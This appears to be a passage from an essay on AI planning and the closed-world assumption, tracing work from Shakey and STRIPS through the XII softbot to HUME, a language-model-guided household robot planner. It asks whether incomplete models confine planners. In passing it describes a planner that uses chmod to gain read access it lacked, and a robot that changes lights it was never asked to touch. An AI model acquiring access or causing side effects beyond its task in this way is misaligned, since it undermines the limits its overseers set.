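One could reply that what these assumptions were meant to do is irrelevant to whether they confine a planner. A river can keep cattle in a field although nobody dug it for that purpose, and a farmer who wants to know whether the cattle will get out should check how deep it is. Similarly, if a planner never considers the paint store, the effect on the solvents is the same whether the owner or the surveyor left it off the map.

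We can tell from what Reiter, McCarthy, Fikes and Nilsson wrote and did whether they meant to confine their programs. Reiter wanted to save space and effort, Fikes and Nilsson wanted to get a planner working, and McCarthy wanted to describe how people understand a puzzle. Their intentions do not settle the practical question of whether a closed model keeps a robot from affecting things.

Whether a limit was intended affects whether it lasts. The farmer can rely on the river to hold the cattle only until someone upstream diverts it to water a crop, and that person will not think to ask about cattle. Shakey's cable restricted the robot far more firmly than anything in its model, but it appears in the project's reports only as an inconvenience, so there was no reason to keep it once radio was available. Similarly, if a closed model happens to keep a planner out of trouble, the next engineer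 may well add the missing objects to improve the plans, as the models' designers would have recommended.

Intentions also affect what people test. The factory owner has a reason to check that her robot stays away from the solvents, for instance by leaving the door open and watching. Reiter proved that his assumption gives consistent answers for Horn databases, and Lifschitz proved the conditions under which a STRIPS model stays true. Neither was trying to show that a program would leave alone what its model left out, so their proofs don't support using an incomplete model as a barrier.

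## Planning when some facts are unknown

Under the closed-world assumption, a doorway with no recorded obstacle counts as clear, whether the robot has looked and found none or has never looked. A planner needs "unknown" as a third answer besides "true" and "false" to tell the two cases apart. It also needs a way to find out whether unknown facts are true, and a way to tell when the robot has looked enough.

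### Checking Shakey's plans against the world

Shakey's designers dealt with part of this problem after planning. Fikes and Nilsson attributed differences between planned and actual states to errors in the robot's model, faults in its moving parts, or both. The two states rarely matched exactly, but they did not have to, because most facts about a situation do not affect the rest of the plan.

Making a new plan after every action would have avoided many of these difficulties, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, thought it would be too slow. STRIPS took just over two minutes to find a four-action plan for one of their test problems, and more than twelve minutes to find a seven-action plan for another. They therefore kept the original plan and had a program called PLANEX check it after each action, using the kernels described earlier (the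 facts that must hold at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed).

PLANEX read the kernels off a triangle table. Suppose the robot is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from room R2 through door D1. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back. In the table, each action has a row for the facts it needs and a column for the facts it adds. There is an extra column for what the plan needs from the initial model and an extra row for the goal. Without the entries that nothing later depends on, the table looks like this:

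| | From the initial model | Added by going through D1 | Added by pushing Box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go through D1** | robot in R1; D1 joins R1 and R2 | | |
| **Push Box 1 back** | Box 1 in R2; D1 joins R1 and R2 | robot in R2 | |
| **Goal: a box in R1** | Box 1 is a box | | Box 1 in R1 |

To find the kernel for an action, we take its row and every row below it, but only the columns to the left of the action's column. For the push, this gives four facts: Box 1 is in R2, D1 joins the two rooms, the robot is in R2, and Box 1 is a box. "Box 1 in R1" is not among them because the push will make it true. If the four facts hold, the robot can push the box, however the robot got to R2.

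PLANEX could also change the details of a plan, because it worked from a general version with variables in place of particular doors and rooms. If the robot was going through a second room into a third and found the door between them locked, PLANEX might reuse the first part of the plan with different values and take the robot from the second room through a fourth into the third.

However, PLANEX tested a kernel by trying to prove it from the robot's model, and a proof can fail because a fact is false or because the model has no record of it. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged that the monitor took the sensor readings as given and never collected more data when it could not determine whether a statement was true. So if the box's position was missing from the model, PLANEX fell back on an earlier kernel or called for a new plan, just as it would have if the box had moved, even though turning the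 camera towards the box might have shown that nothing was wrong.

### Why unknown facts make planning harder

A planner that allows for unknown facts has to plan for several possible states at once. Suppose that one of the two routes between rooms A and B, the doorway or the corridor, is blocked, and nobody knows which. If the robot has no way to look, it needs a single sequence of actions that works in both cases, but none exists because either route may be the blocked one. If the robot can look at the doorway first, it can follow a branching plan, pushing the box through the doorway if it is clear and taking the corridor otherwise.

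Whether or not the planner can make observations, it has to search among sets of possible states, which far outnumber the states themselves. If n facts can each be true or false, there are 2^n states. A set can include or leave out each state, so there are 2^(2^n) sets. Three facts give 8 states and 256 sets. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and the number of sets has 309 digits.

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by the time or memory that a program needs in the worst case as the problem grows. They call a problem complete for a class, such as PSPACE, if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For the question of whether a plan exists, they have established the following:

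| What the planner has to work with | Difficulty | What the class allows |
|---|---|---|
| one known initial state, actions with certain results | PSPACE-complete | memory that grows as a polynomial |
| several possible states, no observation | EXPSPACE-complete | memory that grows exponentially |
| several possible states, partial observation, actions with uncertain results | 2-EXPTIME-complete | time that grows doubly exponentially, as 2^(2^n) does |

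In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Bylander proved the result for known states under the closed-world assumption. The shortest plan can be exponentially long, so a program may not have enough memory to store it, but the program can still check whether a plan exists. To check whether at most N actions lead from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point and repeats the check on each half with N/2 actions. At any time it has to store only one halfway state for each level of halving, and a plan of a million actions needs about twenty levels.

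Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, established the result for planning without observation. One can still search by halving, but each halfway point is now a set of states, and listing its members can take up to 2^n entries, so the memory grows exponentially. The plans can also be much longer. Haslum and Jonsson showed that if any plan exists, one exists with at most 2^(2^n) actions, because a plan never needs to return to a set of states it has already passed through.

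*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) gives the result for partial observation. The planner needs to find only one action that works at each step, but it can't choose what the robot will see or which result an uncertain action will have, so it needs a way to continue in every case. This makes planning resemble a game against an opponent. In the worst case, a program may have to examine all 2^(2^n) sets. Looking makes it possible to solve problems like that of the blocked route, but it also makes it harder to determine whether a problem has a solution.

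Rintanen also showed that the extra difficulty depends on actions having uncertain results. If every action has only one possible result in each state, planning with partial observation is EXPSPACE-complete, the same as planning with no observation.

These results all concern the worst case, and they do not show that closed-world planning is easy. Bylander called his findings "not encouraging" for planners meant to work in any domain. But the results explain why someone building a practical planner might hesitate to represent everything that could be true.

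Haslum and Jonsson found a more compact way to represent ignorance. If the planner records each fact as true, false or unknown, independently of the others, and every action preserves this independence, planning without observation is only PSPACE-complete. Ten facts then give 3^10 = 59,049 possible records. Without the restriction, the count has 309 digits.

Such a record can list "the doorway is blocked" and "the corridor is blocked" as unknown, but it cannot express that exactly one of them is true. So a robot that finds the doorway blocked cannot conclude that the corridor is clear, and has to go and look.

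### XII's two databases

A planner called XII, for "eXecution and Incomplete Information", used this less demanding kind of record and added a second one. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how XII controlled a "softbot", a software robot that found and moved files on a Unix computer. The softbot sent commands to the computer and read the replies to find out what had happened. Nobody could give it a complete list of files in advance, but a single command could list everything in one directory.

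XII keeps its facts in a database called DM, which marks each listed atom as true or false. It has to list false atoms explicitly, because a missing atom may simply be unknown. The second database, DC, records the matters on which DM is complete. Its entries have the form LCW(Φ), where LCW stands for local closed-world information. The entry means that if any instance of Φ is true in the world, DM contains it. For example,

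LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

means that DM lists every file *f* in the directory /tex.

To determine whether an atom is true, XII first looks for it in DM and returns the recorded value if it is there. Otherwise, XII checks whether DC covers the atom. If it does, the atom is false. If not, the atom is unknown.

Suppose the softbot runs the command `ls -a`, which lists all the files in a directory, and finds that /tex contains paper.tex and proofs.tex. XII adds both facts to DM and the entry above to DC. If its databases were empty before, it can now answer these questions as follows:

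| Question | In DM? | Covered by DC? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is paper.tex in /tex? | yes, as true | (no need to check) | true |
| Is foo in /tex? | no | yes | false |
| Is foo in /papers? | no | no | unknown |
| Does paper.tex have 42 words? | no | no | unknown |

One entry in DC replaces an infinite number of negative facts, one for every possible file name not in /tex. Reiter's assumption saves the same effort, but it would also make the answers to the last two questions false. Golden and colleagues stress that XII does not make a closed-world assumption about /tex, because the softbot has carried out an action that gives it complete information. Golden, Weld and Etzioni call their approach "a middle position" in a companion paper on the theory, *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (1994).

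XII can also combine entries in DC. If it has a complete record of the files in /tex and of the files Smith owns, it can list all of Smith's files in /tex without running another command.

XII can rely on its information being complete only if the modeller has described the command accurately. In the description of `ls -a`, the softbot observes every file in the directory, and XII automatically derives the entry for DC from the word "every". Without `-a`, the command omits files whose names begin with a dot. If a modeller gave plain `ls` the same description, XII would record that it had seen every file and infer that a hidden file such as `.login` did not exist.

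### Goals about every file

A goal about all the files in a directory depends on domain closure, like the goal of having every box in room B. If the goal is to print all the files in /papers, and the model contains only a.dvi and b.dvi, a classical planner replaces the goal with "a.dvi is printed and b.dvi is printed".

XII has two main ways of handling such goals. If a single command affects every file, XII can use it without finding out which files there are. To make all the files in a directory readable by a group of users, for instance, it can run `chmod g+r *`. (Here too the modeller has to be careful. The asterisk normally skips names that begin with a dot, so hidden files would keep their old permissions.)

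To print all the files in /papers, XII first sets a subgoal of having complete information about them. It plans to run `ls -a`, runs it, and only then plans how to print each file on the list. A planner that had to finish its plan before acting would need a branch for every list the command might return, which XII avoids by alternating between planning and acting.

The drawback is that the softbot may do something irreversible before XII has a complete plan. Golden and colleagues give the example of the Unix command `rm`, which deletes files, and compare the difficulty to Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors without knowing what is behind it. Opening the right door is a plan that succeeds, but no planner could guarantee to find it. They thought branching plans were more appropriate for critical work with irreversible actions, although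 the time needed to make them grows exponentially.

### How the softbot loses complete information

An entry in DC can stop being true after any action. Suppose the softbot has run `ls -la` in /papers, which also gives the length of each file, so DC records that XII has all the lengths. Golden and colleagues distinguish two ways of losing this:

- Information loss: the softbot compresses myfile.txt. The file now has a different length, which XII does not know.
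- Domain growth: the softbot moves a new file, xii.tex, into the directory. XII may never have learned its length.

In both cases, XII can no longer treat its record of file lengths in /papers as complete. If a file is moved out, XII still has the lengths of all the files that remain. An action can also create complete information without any observation. After the softbot deletes everything in /tex, XII has a complete record of the directory's contents, even if its earlier record was incomplete.

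XII checks for such losses while planning. If a step would compress a file after XII reads all the lengths but before it uses them, XII can move the compression before the reading or after the use. If a step creates a new file, XII can add another step to find its length. Some changes don't matter. If XII needs the lengths of only the PostScript files in a directory, for example, it can safely add a file of another type.

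XII must similarly protect a goal about every file after achieving it. If the softbot has made all the files in /tex readable by the group and a later step creates new.tex, XII must ensure that new.tex is also readable by the group or is not in /tex.

XII gives up the closure of facts but keeps the closure of effects. The modeller must still specify everything an action changes, including any facts it makes unknown. Entries in DC persist like other facts unless an action's description implies that they are no longer true. XII also assumes that it will be informed if anyone else changes the files. If a colleague saves foo in /tex just after the softbot has run `ls -a`, XII will answer that foo is not there, and it will not look again because DC covers the question. Golden and colleagues reduced this risk in the softbot by giving entries in both databases expiry times and by having the softbot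 recover from errors caused by wrong information.

### When the planner can stop looking

An open-world planner also has trouble knowing when to stop searching for something it hasn't found. Golden and colleagues imagine asking a softbot for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. It contacts the airline and finds no such fare. But unless it can tell that the airline has provided all its fares, it has to go on to try travel agents. Some agents are in several directories and have several telephone numbers, so it may contact the same one repeatedly.

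Each attempt may also require other actions first. For example, the softbot must be in the right directory and have permission to read it before it can run `ls`, and XII may plan further steps to meet these conditions. An unreadable directory therefore may not stop an open-world planner, which can make getting read permission a subgoal. If it has a command that changes permissions, such as `chmod`, it may use that command to look inside.

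XII uses local closed-world information to avoid redundant observations. It does not plan or carry out an observation if DC already covers the question. It checks this when it lists the actions that might help with a goal, as it builds the plan, and just before the softbot acts. It checks during planning because a question about an unspecified directory may become one about /tex as XII fills in the plan.

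Golden and colleagues measured the benefit of LCW by having the softbot attempt two sets of problems with and without it. The softbot had to move files or find them, for example a file of more than 5,000 words that contained the word "theorem". Both databases were empty at the start of each run, but the softbot kept what it learned from one problem to the next.

| | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds | Problems unfinished |
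|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First set (22 problems)** | | | | |
| with LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
| **Second set (14 problems)** | | | | |
| with LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
| without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

In a typical file search without LCW, the softbot made sixteen unnecessary calls to `ls` and six unnecessary requests for the name of its current directory. With LCW, it made no unnecessary observations. Maintaining DC, which held 155 entries on average, added less than 15 per cent to the time spent on each plan.

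LCW cut the number of steps by a factor of thirteen in the first set and two and a half in the second. The reduction was probably larger in the first set because nine of its 22 problems had no solution, whereas all of those in the second did. When no file meets the description, a planner with LCW can establish this and give up. Without LCW, the softbot kept making observations in what Golden and colleagues call the "forlorn hope" that one of them would help.

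The softbot had a limit of 100 CPU seconds for each problem, so the figures without LCW would have been higher without the limit. If each unfinished problem counts as 100 seconds, the eight in the first set account for 800 of the 966 seconds taken without LCW. The one in the second set accounts for 100 of the 160, which leaves 60 seconds for the other thirteen problems. With LCW, all fourteen took 94 seconds. So LCW may have saved little or no time on the easier problems, and most of the gain came from problems that the softbot could not finish without it.

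Golden and colleagues wrote that much more experimentation was necessary. Three years later, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997) reported that the technique had cut the number of actions the softbot executed a hundredfold and made XII correspondingly faster. An inference took about 2 milliseconds and an update about 1.2.

The method is sound but incomplete. Its conclusions follow from the two databases, but it misses some that it could have drawn. In Etzioni's tests, it made over 99 per cent of the desired inferences. An incomplete method is better for a planner than an unsound one. If XII wrongly treats a question as open, the softbot may run an unnecessary command, but if it wrongly treats one as closed, the softbot may never find a file that exists.

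### Windows of expertise

XII can only record complete information about simple combinations of facts joined by "and". Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas (2000), in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, extended the method to allow limited use of "or" and "not". Their example is a drone that has pointed its camera at a region and assumes that it has seen every moving vehicle there except grey ones. There are four cars:

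- A blue car is moving in the region, so the drone has seen it.
- A grey car is moving there too, but the assumption does not cover grey cars.
- A green car is in the region, but there is no record of whether it is moving.
- A yellow car is moving somewhere else.

The answer for each of the last three cars is "unknown" rather than "not seen", because another sensor might have picked them up.

Doherty and colleagues use circumscription to define what follows from such statements. McCarthy had found circumscription hard to automate, but they showed that for a restricted class of formulas, a program can turn it into an ordinary database query and answer that query in polynomial time. Their method draws every conclusion that follows from this definition, including all those that XII's method draws. However, it applies only to a single state, and they had not yet worked out how to update the statements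 after an action, which XII could already do.

Databases outside planning can also mix complete and incomplete information. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* (Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, 2007) describes a computer science department's telephone list that is complete for the department's own members but not for outside collaborators. Bart Delvaux is a member, so any number not listed for him is not his. Leen Desmet belongs to the philosophy department, so she may have a number that the list leaves out.

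Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues call the area in which a database is complete its "window of expertise". If the window includes everything, we get Reiter's closed-world assumption, and if it is empty, we get the open-world assumption. But we may not know who is inside the window. If a database is complete only for members of a department, and its record of membership is incomplete, we cannot tell whether a number not listed for a possible member is false or unknown. Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues proved that finding the exact answers is intractable in general when windows can depend on other facts in this way, so they developed a faster method that may miss some certain answers but never presents an uncertain one as certain.

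Both of these later systems still assume domain closure. Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues call it a "drastic assumption", since a database often does not name everything that exists, and note that one can avoid it by restricting the questions and the windows. Doherty and colleagues motivate their work with a drone that keeps encountering new objects, but still include domain closure among their axioms.

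## Planning with unknown objects and unknown effects

A planner that can mark a fact as unknown still needs a symbol for the thing the fact is about. Off and Zhang (2011), in *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to find a red mug. The only mug in its model is Bob's, which is in the kitchen and has no recorded colour. Bob's mug may be red, or there may be a red mug that is not in the model. A closed-world planner finds no red mug and fails. It would fail in the same way if the goal were to find Bob's mug in the office, which really is impossible because the mug cannot be in two rooms at once.

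Off and Zhang designed their planner to identify missing information. When it can't complete a plan, it returns the part it has found so far, along with facts that would let it continue. For the red mug, it can ask for either the colour of Bob's mug or another red mug.

The model may also omit an action's effects. For example, a robot's model may include two switches on a wall but not specify which one controls the living-room light. Under the STRIPS assumption, the planner treats pressing either switch as having no effect on the light, so it finds no plan for turning the light off.

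Most planners keep a fixed list of objects because, before searching, they make a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects, so that push(p, q) becomes push(A, doorway), push(doorway, B) and so on. They cannot make copies for objects that are not on the list. *Planning as Theorem Proving with Heuristics* (2023) identifies this copying as the main reason for relying on domain closure, the assumption that the listed objects are the only ones, and calls that assumption unrealistic.

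### Earlier open-world planners

One alternative was to return to theorem proving. Finzi, Pirri and Reiter (2000), in *Open World Planning in the Situation Calculus*, built a planner that converts a question about the state after some actions into an equivalent question about the initial state. For example, to determine whether a second box is in corridor c1 or c2 after the robot pushes the first one, the planner checks whether the second box was in c1 or c2 at the start.

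Like Reiter's successor state axioms, this method allows for unknown facts but not unknown effects. One of the two provers that Finzi and colleagues used, Relsat, works only on formulas without variables, so the modeller has to list the objects. Other planners based on theorem proving can work without such a list. *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains* (2025) considers problems in which the set of objects changes during planning, and looks for plans that are correct in several infinite logical models at once. It traces the foundations of this work to Reiter.

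*PSIPLAN* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2000) introduced a compact way to state negative facts about objects the planner does not know about. Suppose the directory /tex contains a PostScript file, a.ps, and a file of unknown format, fig. PSIPLAN can record that no file in /tex is PostScript except a.ps and possibly fig, which covers every other possible file name. The local closed-world information used in XII cannot record such an exception, so a single file of unknown format would invalidate the whole entry about PostScript files in /tex.

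Exceptions also help when files move. Suppose fig is in another directory, /img, and the planner has recorded that a.ps is the only PostScript file outside /img. The softbot then moves fig to /tex. If the planner kept its record unchanged, it would wrongly conclude that fig is not a PostScript file. PSIPLAN adds fig in /tex to the exceptions and keeps the rest of the record.

Babaian and Schmolze's *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (2006) reports that PSIPLAN can do open-world reasoning in polynomial time, even if the set of objects is unknown or infinite. However, the paper assumes that all the planner's information is correct and that each action's description lists everything the action might change.

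Goals about every object remain difficult. *What Does a Household Robot Need To Know?*, a set of workshop slides, argues that such goals make sense only for known objects, so a robot clearing tables should aim to "remove all known objects from all known tables". This goal doesn't cover the unrecorded box in room A.

### A victim and a magazine that may not exist

A robot may need to plan for a particular object before it has any evidence that the object exists. In *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues (2010) solved this by giving an ordinary closed-world planner imaginary objects. Their search-and-rescue robot had to reach the end of a corridor by a deadline. On the way, it received another goal, to report any injured people in the rooms along the corridor, usually for a reward of 100 units per person.

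Whenever the robot detected a doorway, the program added a room containing an imaginary injured person to the model. The planner could then make a plan to enter the room and report the person. After the robot looked inside, the program removed the imaginary person and treated the question of whether the room held an injured person as closed.

Talamadupula and colleagues ran the robot sixteen times in a corridor with three rooms, using a green box for an injured person and a blue box for an uninjured one. They varied the deadline, whether actions had a cost, whether reporting earned a reward, and whether reporting was compulsory. With the shorter deadline, the robot had time to enter only the first room. It entered that room in six of the eight runs and passed it in the two where reporting was optional and earned nothing. The planner could represent an injured person it had not seen, but it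 sent the robot to look only when the goals made that worthwhile.

Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues (2017), in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, made guesses part of the plan itself. Their robot, Dora, had to find a magazine in an unfamiliar office building without a map. Its plan began with "assumptive actions", which add assumptions to the planner's state without moving the robot:

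- an unexplored place leads to a meeting room (probability 0.3);
- the meeting room contains a magazine (probability 0.8).

The plan then had Dora go to the unexplored place, choose where to point its camera, and search. The probability of success was about 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the cost was 207 units, 200 of them for the search.

Dora replanned whenever its map changed. After three minutes it had found a meeting room, so its plan now depended only on the assumption about the magazine, and the probability of success was 0.8. But Dora did not find the magazine there or in the office where it had started. It then looked for further assumptions that would explain the failure, and planned to find a person and ask whether the room had a container with a magazine inside.

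Dora's guesses came from a stored graph of room types and object types. Dora could combine these types in new ways, for instance by guessing that a certain kind of object is often in cupboards. But somebody had to provide the types and the possible causes of failure.

### Language models as a source of guesses

Large language models made it possible to get such guesses without building a graph for each kind of building, because their training text contains a lot about where people keep plates and what toasters do. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, presented at a robotics conference in Sydney in July 2026, Anxing Xiao and colleagues note that earlier planners needed extensive manual work to define objects, properties, effects and their probabilities.

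A language model can also write the whole plan, but then it is hard to separate the robot's observations from the language model's guesses. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) warns that planners with unverified hypotheses "can fail catastrophically" when the hypotheses are wrong. It also criticises methods that commit to one likely hypothesis. Its own method plans for several at once and tracks how likely each is.

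Xiao and colleagues avoided probabilities because they did not think language models could yet provide reliable ones. Their system, HUME (Hypothesis-driven Uncertainty-aware Model Expansion), marks each guess as true, false or unknown. It plans as if its current guesses were right, but includes steps to check them.

### How HUME plans to fetch a thick towel

HUME starts with a map of rooms and large furniture, and with PDDL descriptions of what the robot can do. In the household experiments, the robot could navigate, pick up, place, open, close and "trigger" (operate a device). The map did not include small objects.

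One of the examples that Xiao and colleagues give the language model is the instruction to take a thick towel to a bed. A language model translates this into a logical goal: some object is a towel, is thick, and is at a bed. HUME compares the goal with its model and finds that "towel" and "thick" are missing. It then asks for likely guesses:

- h1: There is a towel on the towel rack. The robot can check this when it is at the rack.
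- h2: The towel is thick. This depends on h1, and the robot can check it while holding the towel.

HUME can also guess the effect of an action, for example that pressing a certain button turns on the kitchen light. The robot can check this guess when it is in the kitchen.

HUME adds the guesses to the model, along with a verification action for each. It then uses Fast Downward, an ordinary closed-world planner, to find a plan: go to the rack, verify h1, pick up the towel, verify h2, go to the bed, and put the towel down. The planner still works in a closed world, but HUME can change the model before the next search.

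The planner considers only the favourable result of a check, although a real check can have either result. During execution, a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images) judges from camera images whether HUME guessed a property or effect correctly. To check whether an object exists, HUME compares its guess with what an object detector has found. If the guess is wrong, HUME records this to avoid repeating it, asks for new guesses and plans again.

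HUME favors plans that verify guesses early by raising the cost of an action from 1 to 10 if it involves an object with an unverified guess. Picking up the towel always costs 10, since the robot cannot check the thickness until it is holding the towel. Putting it down costs 10 if either guess is still unverified and 1 if both have passed verification. The penalty does not forbid acting on an unverified guess, but HUME can also make verification part of the goal.

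If the language model gives no condition for verifying a guess, HUME treats the guess as true without checking it. One such guess in its prompts is that operating a toaster toasts whatever is in it.

This procedure avoids much of the computation that makes planning with unknown facts so hard. If there are m unknown facts with k possible values each, b possible actions at each step and d steps, Xiao and colleagues compare these worst cases:

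- planning directly under uncertainty: (b × kᵐ)ᵈ
- guessing, then planning as if the guesses were right: kᵐ × bᵈ

With two unknown facts, three values each, five actions and four steps, the first expression is 45⁴ = 4,100,625 and the second is 9 × 625 = 5,625. HUME saves this work by not planning in advance for every possible result of a check. But a robot may discover that a guess was wrong only after doing something it cannot undo.

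### Forty seconds on an unfamiliar microwave

In another test, a humanoid robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. Its model included the effects of the mode, start and stop buttons. It also included the buttons for increasing and decreasing the time, but not how much each press changed the time.

The language model predicted that each press would add 10 seconds. If the timer starts at zero, reaching 40 seconds would take 40 / 10 = 4 presses. But when HUME compared the last two camera images, it found that the press had added only 5 seconds, so it corrected the effect in the planning model and planned again. If it made this check after one press, 35 seconds remained, which required 35 / 5 = 7 more presses. Without the check, the timer would have been at 20 seconds after four presses, instead of the 40 in the planning model.

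After this correction, the robot set the timer to 40 seconds without checking the step size again. On a microwave whose steps get longer at higher settings, the corrected model could have been wrong too.

The language model had some help with its guess from the prompt, which described the button as adjusting a value that depends on the current mode and included an example in which a different button added 10 seconds. So HUME only had to discover how much the button changed the time, not whether it did.

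### Does checking the guesses help?

Xiao and colleagues compared six approaches, combining two planners with three ways of handling missing knowledge. One was a formal planner that searches PDDL models. The other was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from April 2025, which wrote plans directly. Each planner worked without guesses, with guesses treated as facts, or with guesses to verify. GPT-4.1 supplied all the guesses.

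They tested all six in three settings:

- **Blocks:** The robot had to arrange three to eight simulated blocks and use machines to make some of them hot, clean, wet and so on. Half of the machines had no labels.
- **Simulated houses:** The robot had eight tasks, such as putting a polished-gold vase on a desk, in each of five houses. A house had 52 objects and 34 locations on average.
- **Real home:** A robot with one arm attempted five tasks in three rooms, with three trials each.

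The success rates were:

| Planner | Treatment of guesses | Blocks | Simulated houses | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | none added | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Formal | taken as facts | 42% | 65% | 27% |
| Formal | verified | 87% | 82% | 93% |
| Language model | none added | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| Language model | taken as facts | 36% | 49% | 27% |
| Language model | verified | 69% | 57% | 87% |

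The formal planner never succeeded without guesses because every goal required something its model lacked. Guesses alone made many problems solvable, but they did not help the language model in the real home. Each approach had only fifteen trials there, so 27 per cent is four successes and 93 per cent is fourteen.

Checking mattered so much in the real home because Xiao and colleagues had placed similar objects around it, including a fish burger in the refrigerator, a chicken burger on the kitchen island, and two remote controls, only one of which had a red button. An approach that treated guesses as facts might put whichever remote it found first into the cabinet and count the task as finished. HUME had the robot pick up that remote, found no red button, and sent the robot to look for another.

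The formal planner was also better at ordering actions. The robot could not open a cabinet while holding something, so the planner had it open the cabinet before fetching the remote. Plans from the language model sometimes had the robot pick up an object before opening the place where it belonged, or try to pick up a second object when its hand was full.

Verifying guesses makes the robot travel farther. The experiments also used a score that gives less credit for a success if the robot took a longer route than necessary. Dividing this score by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs. For the formal planner in the simulated houses, that was 0.50 / 0.65 = 77 per cent when it treated guesses as facts and 0.58 / 0.82 = 71 per cent when it verified them. Some of the difference may be because verification allowed the planner to complete harder tasks.

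The real-home figures measure planning more than the robot's overall reliability, because the researchers let the robot retry failed movements and, if it dropped something, put things back as the plan expected. The remaining failures usually came from incorrect checks. A robot holding a burger from the side could cover the label and mistake fish for chicken, and holding a remote from the bottom could hide the red button from the camera.

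### When a language model makes planning worse

Adding a language model does not always help. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of combining one with Fast Downward, with a limit of three minutes per problem, excluding calls to the language model. Fast Downward alone solved 26 of 50 block-stacking problems, and it solved 40 when a program divided each problem into smaller ones.

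They then added DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to help with the parts that Fast Downward could not solve. When DeepSeek-R1 chose the next action, the number of solved problems fell to 37. When it instead predicted an intermediate state for the planner to aim for, the number rose to 49. In a domain about moving and stacking crates, suggested actions raised the number of solved problems from 15 of 22 to 17, and predicted states raised it to 19. A loss of three problems in one domain is therefore weak evidence that suggesting actions is harmful in general.

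Their test on a domain called Mystery suggests that the advice depends on meaningful names. Mystery is a transport problem in which random words replace the names of the actions, predicates and objects. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved none of the 30 problems on their own. Fast Downward solved 15, and neither kind of advice from DeepSeek-R1 increased that number. Changing the names makes no difference to a formal planner, but it removes the associations that a language model uses to guess what an action is for. A household robot could face a similar problem with a device whose buttons have no meaningful labels.

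Yu and colleagues gave the planner a complete model and used the language model only to guide the search. The planner checked every part of the final plan, so bad guidance could slow the search or prevent it from finding a plan, but could not make the planner accept an invalid plan. In HUME, the language model supplies part of the planner's model. If a wrong guess passes verification, or HUME never checks it, the planner can find a plan that is valid in the model but fails in the world.

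### What remains closed

The open-world planners in this section remove different closures:

| Method | Facts | Objects | Effects | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues | open in the initial state | closed | closed | closed |
| Babaian and Schmolze | open | open | closed | closed |
| Talamadupula and colleagues | open for matters the goal specifies | open for types the goal specifies | closed | closed |
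| Hanheide and colleagues | open | open for known types | open only to listed causes of failure | closed |
| HUME | open for facts the task needs | open for objects the task needs | open for effects the task needs | open to words in the instruction |

HUME relaxes the closed-world assumption the most, but only as far as the task requires. It gets missing concepts from the instruction, so it can add "thick" when somebody asks for a thick towel. In the household experiments, its object detector also recognised only a fixed list of types. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions could find missing concepts by analysing failures.

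The robot's skills are fixed as well. HUME can guess that triggering a switch turns off a light because "trigger" is already one of its actions. It cannot invent a new kind of movement, so better guesses about objects will not help with a task that needs a skill the robot lacks.

In practice, HUME gives up the STRIPS assumption only for effects that would help with the task. It looks for missing effects by checking which conditions in the goal it cannot yet achieve. A goal of a hot burger can therefore prompt a search for what might heat one, but a goal of having a box in room B does not prompt a search for what else might happen when the robot pushes the box through the doorway. HUME can search a house for a polished-gold vase when the instruction mentions one. If the instruction mentions only the box, the planner may still use a description of pushing that does not include breaking a vase.

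Unlike XII, HUME cannot establish that what it is looking for does not exist. It assumes that every task is achievable and stops only when it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of attempts. Xiao and colleagues did not let the language model declare a task impossible, because they thought it might do so too soon.

### Why researchers opened the model

Researchers relaxed the closed-world assumption mainly because robots with closed models could not do what people wanted. Off and Zhang wanted to find plans when a closed-world planner would find none. Talamadupula and colleagues argued that nobody could describe a search-and-rescue mission completely in advance, because the situation changes and human experts make mistakes. *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming*, a longer article on the same approach, treats open worlds as characteristic of such missions. Xiao and colleagues were concerned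 that household robots fail in situations their stored knowledge does not cover.

Talamadupula and colleagues did consider risk, writing that planning in an open world "introduces the possibility of dangerous faults or nonsensical actions". They thought that calculating a plan's risk would not reduce it, so they had the robot gather information relevant to its goals as it went along.

Xiao and colleagues are concerned about silent failures, in which a robot completes its plan without noticing that a guess was wrong. They also acknowledge that HUME may be too optimistic when a mistake would be serious. Their example is a robot that goes through an unfamiliar door to check a guess and then cannot open it from the other side. They leave such cases to future work on planning under uncertainty.

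Both groups think the danger comes from acting on incomplete or mistaken information. Neither compares the benefits of an open model with any protection a closed one might have provided. If they had seen the closed model as a safeguard, they would probably have discussed what should replace it.

Checking a guess can affect things outside the goal. One of the real-home tasks required HUME's robot to turn off the living-room light. The robot pressed one of two switches, went to the living room, and found that the light was still on. It then pressed the other switch, which turned the light off. The first switch controlled the lights in the kitchen and meeting room, so the robot had presumably changed those. The goal did not mention them, so it did not require the planner to change them back.

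## What a closed model prevents and what it does not

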